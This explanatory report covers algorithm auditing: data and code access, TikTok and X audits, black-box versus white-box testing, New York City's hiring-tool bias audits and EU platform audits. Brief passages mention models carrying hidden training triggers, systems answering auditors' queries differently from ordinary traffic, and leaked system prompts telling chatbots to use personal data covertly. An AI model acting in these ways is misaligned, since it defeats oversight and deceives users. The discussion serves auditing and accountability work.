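**Company logs** cover everyone who used the system, including people who would never volunteer their data. Auditors can use them to count how many people a fault affected or to reconstruct one person's case. Logs don't show what the system would have done with a different input, and a company can hand over a selection that makes the system look good. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists biased samples among the known ways to game an audit, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it. It is safer for auditors to draw the sample themselves, as they did in the invented city.

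**Code** shows which rules a system can apply and what information it uses. It may not include the settings the company uses in practice, and outsiders usually cannot confirm that the company runs the same code it published.

Access to **model internals** can help auditors look for something they would find in outputs only by luck. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the user's politics, but the chatbot may not act on it.

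**Training data** can reveal abusive material or show that a group is under-represented. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that developers can train very different models on the same data, so auditors cannot tell from the data alone how the deployed model behaves. They make a similar point about the training procedure, although it can expose questionable decisions. For example, around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen this weighting could have asked the company to justify it much earlier.

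### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not apply when a brand pays an influencer instead. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok matches both kinds of advertising to minors' interests. Their study was separate from the annual audits the DSA requires.

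The researchers created pairs of accounts, one supposedly belonging to a user aged 16 or 17 and the other to a user aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, interest and German location, and ran at the same time. On the first day, each account searched for videos about its interest, and watched, liked and bookmarked the relevant ones. For the next ten days, in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest.

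An AI model then used three frames from each video to sort it into one of four categories: a formal ad, a promotion that the creator had labelled, an unlabelled promotion, or no advertising. Two researchers independently checked 113 of the videos; one agreed with the model on 90.3 percent of them and the other on 88.5 percent. The team dropped a fourth pair of accounts, with politics as their interest, because both the model and the human checkers had trouble classifying their videos.

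The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos. Of these, 1,346 were advertising, and 55.8 percent of the advertising was unlabelled promotions. To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted that topic's share of the ads shown to the other accounts in its age group. The table gives the result for labelled and unlabelled promotions combined.

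| Account | Formal ads | Promotions | Promotions matching its interest | Same topic, other accounts of that age group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 148 | 91.9% | 5.6% | 86.3 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 240 | 64.2% | 3.7% | 60.5 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | 45 | 88.9% | 5.2% | 83.7 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 233 | 91.8% | 24.6% | 67.2 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 44 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.2 |
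| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 93 | 88.2% | 0.8% | 87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled formal ads. The evidence is weak because the three minors saw only 28 formal ads in total. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. They mark this difference as statistically significant but say the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The audit therefore does not establish whether TikTok profiles minors to choose which formal ads they see.

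The evidence on promotions is much stronger. In the paper's main comparison, profiling was five to eight times stronger in promotions to minors than in formal ads to adults. But promotions to adults also closely matched their interests, so most of this difference is between promotions and formal ads rather than between minors and adults. A feed that has learned to show someone beauty videos will also show beauty promotions, even if the algorithm cannot distinguish commercial videos from others. The audit shows that minors receive commercial content that matches their interests, which the ban was presumably meant to prevent, but it does not show that TikTok set out to target them.

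Each combination of age group and interest also had only one account, so a quirk of one feed could look like an effect of age. The accounts used the website, where likes may not register. They were new and had one interest each, while real teenagers have longer histories and more varied tastes.

### The published code of X

X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated release to find out how much outsiders could learn from it. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code.

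The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished "For You" feed. They listed the features that X had described as live or new, found the code that assembles the feed, and followed its connections to each feature. They set aside any code that the feed no longer reaches. They then traced each piece of information upstream until they either found its source in the release or hit a dead end. Finally, they sorted the components into four classes:

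- *Class I:* the release contains both the logic and the values it uses.
- *Class II:* the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- *Class III:* the code calls an outside service or model that is not in the release.
- *Class IV:* the release contains only a name.

They illustrate the classes with a reply by an author who pays for verification, which X is considering showing to someone who does not follow that author. The release fully shows the rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A ranking model then predicts how likely the viewer is to like the reply, answer it or engage in 13 other ways, and the code combines these predictions into a score. The model is not in the release, and all 30 published ranking weights are set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and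 by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 56 percent of the original score, unless X has changed the defaults. Filters may then remove the post if Grok, X's language model, has labelled it as spam, but the release does not define spam.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in X's released code, including the ranking model, its weights and the instructions for Grok. They also found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paid-verified authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. These boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but nobody outside X can tell how much it matters. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. The code can also record how many left-, right-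 and neutral-labelled posts each viewer receives, but this logging is off by default.

Leftover code could easily have misled the researchers. Files from 2023 contained 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. The references looked like further dead ends until they established that the current feed never reaches them.

Bekavac and Mayer's findings all concern the code X released, which may differ from the code X runs. They could not tell which settings were active or how any feature changed what people saw. In January 2026 X separately published a rewritten recommendation system. They did not analyse it, because they had already started and X's help pages still pointed to the older release. Some of their findings may therefore describe a system that X has replaced.

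The TikTok audit recorded, without the company's cooperation, what a live service sent to particular accounts. Bekavac and Mayer could not have learned this from X's code. But the TikTok audit could not show whether the ranking algorithm uses a person's age or treats promotions differently. The X audit could show which information enters the ranking, but it could not measure the effects. It also uncovered a political label that simulated accounts would probably never detect, since the label does not appear to change the feed. The two methods work best together. For example, now that researchers know from the code that verification enters the ranking, they can ask X to score the same posts with and without it, or test its effect with matched accounts.

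### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than inputs and outputs. Their argument has seven main premises:

1. *Auditors cannot test every input.* They have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that someone planted during training.
2. *Outputs do not separate a system's parts.* If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.
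3. *Test results can mislead.* They depend on the inputs the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.
4. *Explanations based on outputs are unreliable.* Changing an input and watching the output does not always identify the cause of a decision, and a language model's account of its own reasoning is often inaccurate.
5. *Outputs offer little help with repairs.* Developers can retrain a model on the failures an auditor found, but the cause may remain.
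6. *Further access reduces these problems.* With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or retrain a copy of the model to see whether a harmful ability is lying dormant. Documents can show where developers took shortcuts.
7. *Companies can grant this access safely.*

The first premise matters most when someone claims that a system is safe, because one bad answer is enough to prove that the system can fail, but auditors can't rule out failure by collecting any finite number of good answers. The premise matters less for harms that show up in averages. For example, the invented city's auditors could estimate the gap in error rates between English and Spanish from a random sample of questions, without looking inside the model. Much of the evidence for the sixth premise comes from deliberate attacks on image and language models,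 so it may not apply to software that sets prices or ranks job applicants. Black-box access therefore seems too weak to rule out or explain harm, though it is often enough to prove harm.

Outsiders have shown several times that a deployed system's error rates differ between groups. The COMPAS analysis did so, and *Gender Shades* found that IBM's software misjudged the gender of about 35 percent of darker-skinned women but only 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

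Cen and Alur propose that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because only tests of the finished model provide direct evidence about the system people will use. They add that auditors can reuse the same test after a company changes its model, and that the company does not have to reveal its secrets. They agree that such access is not always sufficient, because it cannot reveal what the developers intended, and US law often considers intent. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest.

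A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from ordinary traffic, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform only has to appear fair, and suggests that auditors check its answers against what they already know. Auditors can also hide their test questions in a larger set or ask for a cryptographic proof of fairness, but none of these defences is yet a general solution.

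Companies mainly object that auditors with deeper access could leak a model or its trade secrets, and that a leaked model could help criminals. Some laws partly address this concern. California's privacy law, for example, does not require its risk assessments to disclose trade secrets. In 2021 Google argued while lobbying the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than looking at its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

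Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they check. Confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing could impose penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them. They concede that remote access still needs work, since someone could reconstruct the model from some combinations of results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside access to leading models still depended on the developer's discretion and often stopped at black-box queries, although some developers have since allowed selected evaluators to work inside the company.

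### What documentation and disclosure add

*Can AI be Auditable?* describes a case in which an agency's cooperation helped auditors find discrimination. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to decide whose claims to check, based only on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. After people raised concerns, the agency gave outside auditors its data and documents. The auditors found that these apparently neutral factors led to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The COMPAS journalists also found a disparity, but the vendor disputed the charge of bias. The formula stayed secret, so defendants could not fully challenge their scores.

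A company may also disclose details of a system after outsiders find a problem with it. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. The company published the code and invited others to look for bias. Its own staff and independent researchers confirmed the problem, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm for most image previews.

For chatbots, one useful document is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from online collections of leaked or published texts. They judged instructions on eight dimensions, including privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. A language model proposed labels, trained annotators screened them, and three experts all had to agree before calling an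 instruction problematic. The dataset has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight dimensions, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction.

Some of these instructions would be hard to discover through conversation. One was for the model to work a user's personal information into its answers subtly and never reveal this. A tester might notice that the answers were oddly well informed, but the prompt shows that the developer intended this. Prompts are weak evidence of behaviour, however, because a model may fail to follow an instruction or behave well without one. Lin and colleagues checked copies of the same prompt against each other, but a leaked text can still be incomplete or out of date. They propose that developers submit prompts to independent reviewers in confidence, because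 publishing them could help attackers.

### Legal risks for outside testers

Outside testers often break a platform's terms of service when they create fake accounts or automate them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that the risk of losing an account may deter researchers who need it for other work, and that AI companies do not say clearly which tests they allow. Researchers who use simulated accounts hide that they are fake because the platform might otherwise treat them differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses how laws against fraud can obstruct such work.

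US law on automated data collection remains unsettled. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that collecting public data from a website does not violate the federal hacking law (Techdirt, *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website*, 2022). Some companies have since relied on a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical barriers. Google used it to sue SerpApi, which copies Google's search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to refile, according to Techdirt. Another judge let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi proceed (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

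Both lawsuits concern commercial data collection, so they may not predict how a court would treat an academic or a journalist. Using an AI agent does not remove the legal risk. In a ruling that Techdirt covered in August 2026, a federal appeals court said that under the hacking law, it is a person, not the agent, who accesses a computer. It can be hard to decide which person that is.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers follow agreed rules. This would help, but it depends on each company making the promise and keeping it. EU law offers some protection. Solarova and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act allowed them to breach TikTok's terms because they were studying a systemic risk, one of the broad social harms that the act requires large platforms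 to address. The act also gives approved researchers access to some non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer think this could include source code, although the act does not mention it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

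## Measuring hiring bias under New York City's audit law

New York City requires bias audits of software that screens people for jobs and promotions, whereas the researchers who tested TikTok and read X's code chose their own targets and methods. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in January 2023, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law that July. No other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

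### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

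The law covers jobs at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies based there. It applies to every stage of screening, including the first résumé review. It does not apply when an employer searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. The audit must compare applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not compare them by age, disability or pregnancy. Employers must make sure the tool has been audited, even if they bought it. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with its customers.

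### How an employer can fall outside the law

DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things with its output, which might be a score, a ranking or a recommendation:

- relies on the output alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight and two other criteria 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one, though a recruiter there might still follow the score nearly every time.

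Each employer makes this judgement for itself and does not have to report its reasoning to the city. The law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that completed a survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

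### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The group with the highest selection rate therefore has a ratio of 1, the maximum. A full audit of one tool contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two.

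*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, generally treats a ratio below this threshold as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

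Two hundred applicants reveal little about such a tool. The standard error of the gap, calculated as for the benefits chatbot, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from about −4 to 24 points. The tool might strongly favour men or slightly favour women. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points (known as 80 percent power) at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor would need about

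(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

people in each group. With 100 in each, the chance is only about 30 percent.

DCWP's rule does not require confidence intervals, although they would be useful in its own worked examples, where some groups are small. In the first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. In the second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, as do two of the four women in that group, so the men's ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.67.

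An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate. But a percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is too small to measure. An auditor would have to include the four men in the second example, who are 2.4 percent of 168 people, but could leave out a group of 1,900 in data on 100,000 people. In the audits that Wright and colleagues studied, 20 percent of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

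Each group is compared with the most selected one, so a group that does well by luck lowers everyone else's ratio, and this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. If a tool gave all 14 combined groups the same 50 percent chance of selection, with 100 applicants in each, chance alone would typically put the highest group near 58 percent and the lowest near 42. The lowest ratio would then be about 0.7.

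A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool advances 90 percent of men and 73 percent of women, the women's ratio is 0.81, yet the tool rejects women 2.7 times as often as men.

For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the 200 top scorers, and 120 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67, but the published audit would still show 1.

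### What the published audits contain

DCWP keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and position as a separate audit. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had overwritten an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers archived copies as they went.

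| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% of audits |
| Date of the tool's first use not identifiable | 86% of audits |
| Test data instead of real applicants | 16% of reports |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. Wright and colleagues analysed 13 different reports from the law's first months and found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. If low ratios occurred independently at that rate, about four in ten audits with all 23 ratios would still contain at least one.

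Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race and by combined group. Of these sets of results, 23 percent included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those compared applicants by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The rest showed no clear trend. The ratios alone cannot show whether the difference between the race and sex results reflects racial bias in the tools, because small groups and many comparisons would also produce low ratios by race more often than by sex.

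The city's formula compares each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Most of the ratios that did came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Because of the way DCI combined the data, the comparison group was not always the most selected one. Another audit appears to have ignored groups below 2 percent of the data when choosing the comparison group. This is reasonable, since a tiny group is a poor basis for comparison, but a ratio of 0.85 in one audit may then not be comparable with 0.85 in another.

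**Pooled data** make it hard to tell whose hiring an audit describes. An employer can rely on an audit of several companies' records if it contributed any of its own records or has never used the tool before. The companies need not be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical results. They call these silent duplicates and suspect that they came from the same analysis.

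Pooling can also make bias disappear. Here is an invented example with two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (white applicants) |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of a single vendor's tool, covering 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. Results looked balanced when researchers averaged them across positions, but 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool failed the four-fifths rule for their group. The tool may have failed the rule for some positions by chance, although the average position had more than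 2,300 applications. US employment law assesses adverse impact one position at a time, so an employer with a good pooled audit could still be liable for a particular job.

**Test data** can make an audit uninformative or even misleading. One auditor gave made-up applicants random scores from a standard Python function, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither audit could show how the tool treats real people. One audit based entirely on test data had a dashboard that showed every result in green. DCWP allows test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it has set no standard for significance or for the test data. Statistical significance describes a result rather than an audit, so the phrase gives auditors little guidance.

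### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, and in several audits they left out far more people than they counted. The city does not let auditors infer the missing information, for example from names. This avoids wrong guesses about individuals, but counting the missing applicants could change the result.

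Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could change. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. All *x* might belong to this group, and the tool might have rejected or selected all of them. The group's true selection rate is therefore somewhere between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

If the tool selected 40 of 100 known women, and there are 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate is between 40/150 and 90/150, or 27 and 60 percent. Dividing by a top rate of 50 percent gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.20. (Under the city's formula the women would become the comparison group once their rate passed 50 percent, so 1.20 really means that the men would have the lower ratio.)

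The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios that the researchers could test in this way, including ratios that were already below 0.8 before they accounted for the missing applicants. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, because the people who leave a question blank are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. They emphasised the wider bounds because these require the fewest assumptions about who the missing people are, and because research on how employers collect such data suggested that the milder assumption was also unlikely to hold.

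Auditors could narrow the bounds without guessing anyone's sex or race, because they can find out what the tool decided about applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing those results. The table continues the example with 100 known men, 50 of whom the tool selected, and keeps the men's selection rate fixed.

| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
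|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| Half are women | 32% to 52% | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| The tool selected 20 and rejected 30 | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |

The last row requires no assumption about who the unknown applicants are, yet its range is almost as narrow as the one that assumes half are women. The auditor still could not tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. These bounds leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

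### Missing audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a keen job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample skewed towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ in shops, warehouses or restaurants.

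About 95 percent of the employers in the study had no visible audit, but the study cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. Some might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that their tool is not covered, or might never have heard of the law. Others might still be looking for an auditor, might have posted their report somewhere hard to find, or might have a report that they prefer not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law because they do not know whether the employer needed one.

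Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Withholding an audit can also be cheaper than posting it, because a low ratio could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case that would cost the employer much more than the city's fines. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, by an unknown amount.

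### Enforcement since 2023

In June 2025 DCWP's commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received few.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. No tribunal has confirmed that any of them were violations. All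 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that posted none.

The review also helps explain why there were so few complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of them never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if calls did reach DCWP, applicants would have trouble complaining about a tool that they did not know had screened them.

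DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI, the auditing firm behind most of the ratios above 1. The department agreed to track complaints properly and get technical help in reviewing audits. It declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. The main weakness therefore remains, because employers that publish nothing will still attract little attention.

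The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over early in 2026, and the mayor has expanded its budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the administration's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But there is little sign yet that the city has changed how it enforces Local Law 144. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), which reviewed the law in August, mentions no fines or new rules. That month, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

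### The case for a narrow measure

Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's legislature drew on laws such as New York's for an act that takes effect in October 2027, but that the act requires only notices to applicants and not a bias audit. Whether leaving out the audit is a loss depends on how useful the impact ratio is despite its faults.

The best argument for the ratio is that anyone can check it. If the law had let auditors choose their own methods, each could have picked one that suited the client, and readers would have had no common standard by which to object. Because the city fixed a formula and required the underlying counts, Gerchick and colleagues could spot ratios above 1 and selection rates that did not match the number of people selected in the same table. The Comptroller's staff could re-examine the department's cases for similar reasons. A broader audit might have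 covered age, disability and whether the tool predicts job performance, but its results would have been harder to compare with other audits.

However, outsiders can check only the arithmetic. They cannot see the applicants' records, so they cannot tell whether an auditor picked a flattering period or mix of jobs. Ratios are also hard to compare when one comes from real applicants at one company, another from a pool of companies, and a third from random numbers. The shared formula makes these results look similar, which can make a weak audit more convincing than it should be. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

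The city could fix most of these faults while keeping the impact ratio. It could ask for confidence intervals, bounds for missing data, separate results for each type of job, and rates at the cut-off the employer uses. It could also refuse random test data and publish every audit in one register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend several of these changes, along with tests for more groups and better access for auditors, but they warn that even the full list would probably not be enough.

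Even with better tables, employers could still decide that the law does not cover their tools. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to report how applicants fare without the tool, since a person who avoids a biased algorithm may be assessed by a more biased recruiter. They give the law some credit for making employers measure their tools and think about whether they need them.

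The incentive to hide bad results is harder to remove. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have no safe harbour, a promise that regulators or courts will not use a published audit against them. This protection would make honest reporting less risky, but it could deprive rejected applicants of some of the best evidence that a tool had discriminated against them.

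## Independence in the audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the EU's largest online platforms to undergo an audit every year and publish the report. Unlike employers in New York City, these platforms cannot decide whether the audit law covers them or keep a bad audit private. But each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

### The yearly audit

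The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Nineteen of them published reports in the first round, in late 2024, and 23 in the second, a year later. They range from Facebook and TikTok to Booking.com, Wikipedia and Pornhub. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against services of this size, added Roblox, Reddit and, as a search engine, ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These three must meet the extra duties by the end of December 2026 (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), so their audits are still to come.

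Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, sets out the rules. The auditor has to check all of a platform's obligations under one long chapter of the act, along with any voluntary codes the platform has signed. Only some of these obligations concern AI systems, mainly the ones that recommend posts, target advertising or estimate a user's age. For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

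- *Positive:* the platform complies.
- *Positive with comments:* the platform complies, but the auditor suggests minor improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- *Negative:* the platform does not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty, and must explain any case where the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion.

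If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific changes, and the platform has a month to prepare a report on how it will respond. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and explains how else it will comply. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has to establish the breach itself, so a negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine.

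### A standard made for accounts

The auditors in the first round, except those at X and Wikipedia, followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. Its techniques come from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five of them. The examples in this table are illustrations, not cases from the paper.

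| Technique | Checking a payment in a ledger | Checking a recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: examining records, documents or code | Read the invoice | Read the code and the published description of how ranking works |
| Observation: watching someone carry out a procedure | Watch a manager approve a payment | Watch an engineer switch off personalisation |
| Inquiry: asking people who know | Ask the accountant what the payment was for | Ask the product team what the ranking favours |
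| Confirmation: getting evidence from a third party | Ask the supplier whether the money arrived | Usually impossible, because nobody else has a record of what the system did |
| Re-performance: repeating a procedure independently | Add up the column again | Repeat the test on another account, which may get a different feed |

These techniques work well on a ledger because it stays the same until someone changes it. A rule that two managers must approve every large payment will probably still apply next month, and an auditor who adds up the same column twice should get the same total. A recommender system changes during the audit, because it learns from new data, the company tests new versions on some users, and each feed responds to what its owner watches. Switching off personalisation might transform a feed on Monday but make little difference by Friday, which an auditor who looked only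 on Monday would miss.

Inspection also fails if the platform's description of its own system is wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. For 34 percent of the videos shown to certain test accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the account had commented on similar videos, but those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations to check how the feed works would not be testing TikTok's claims against independent evidence.

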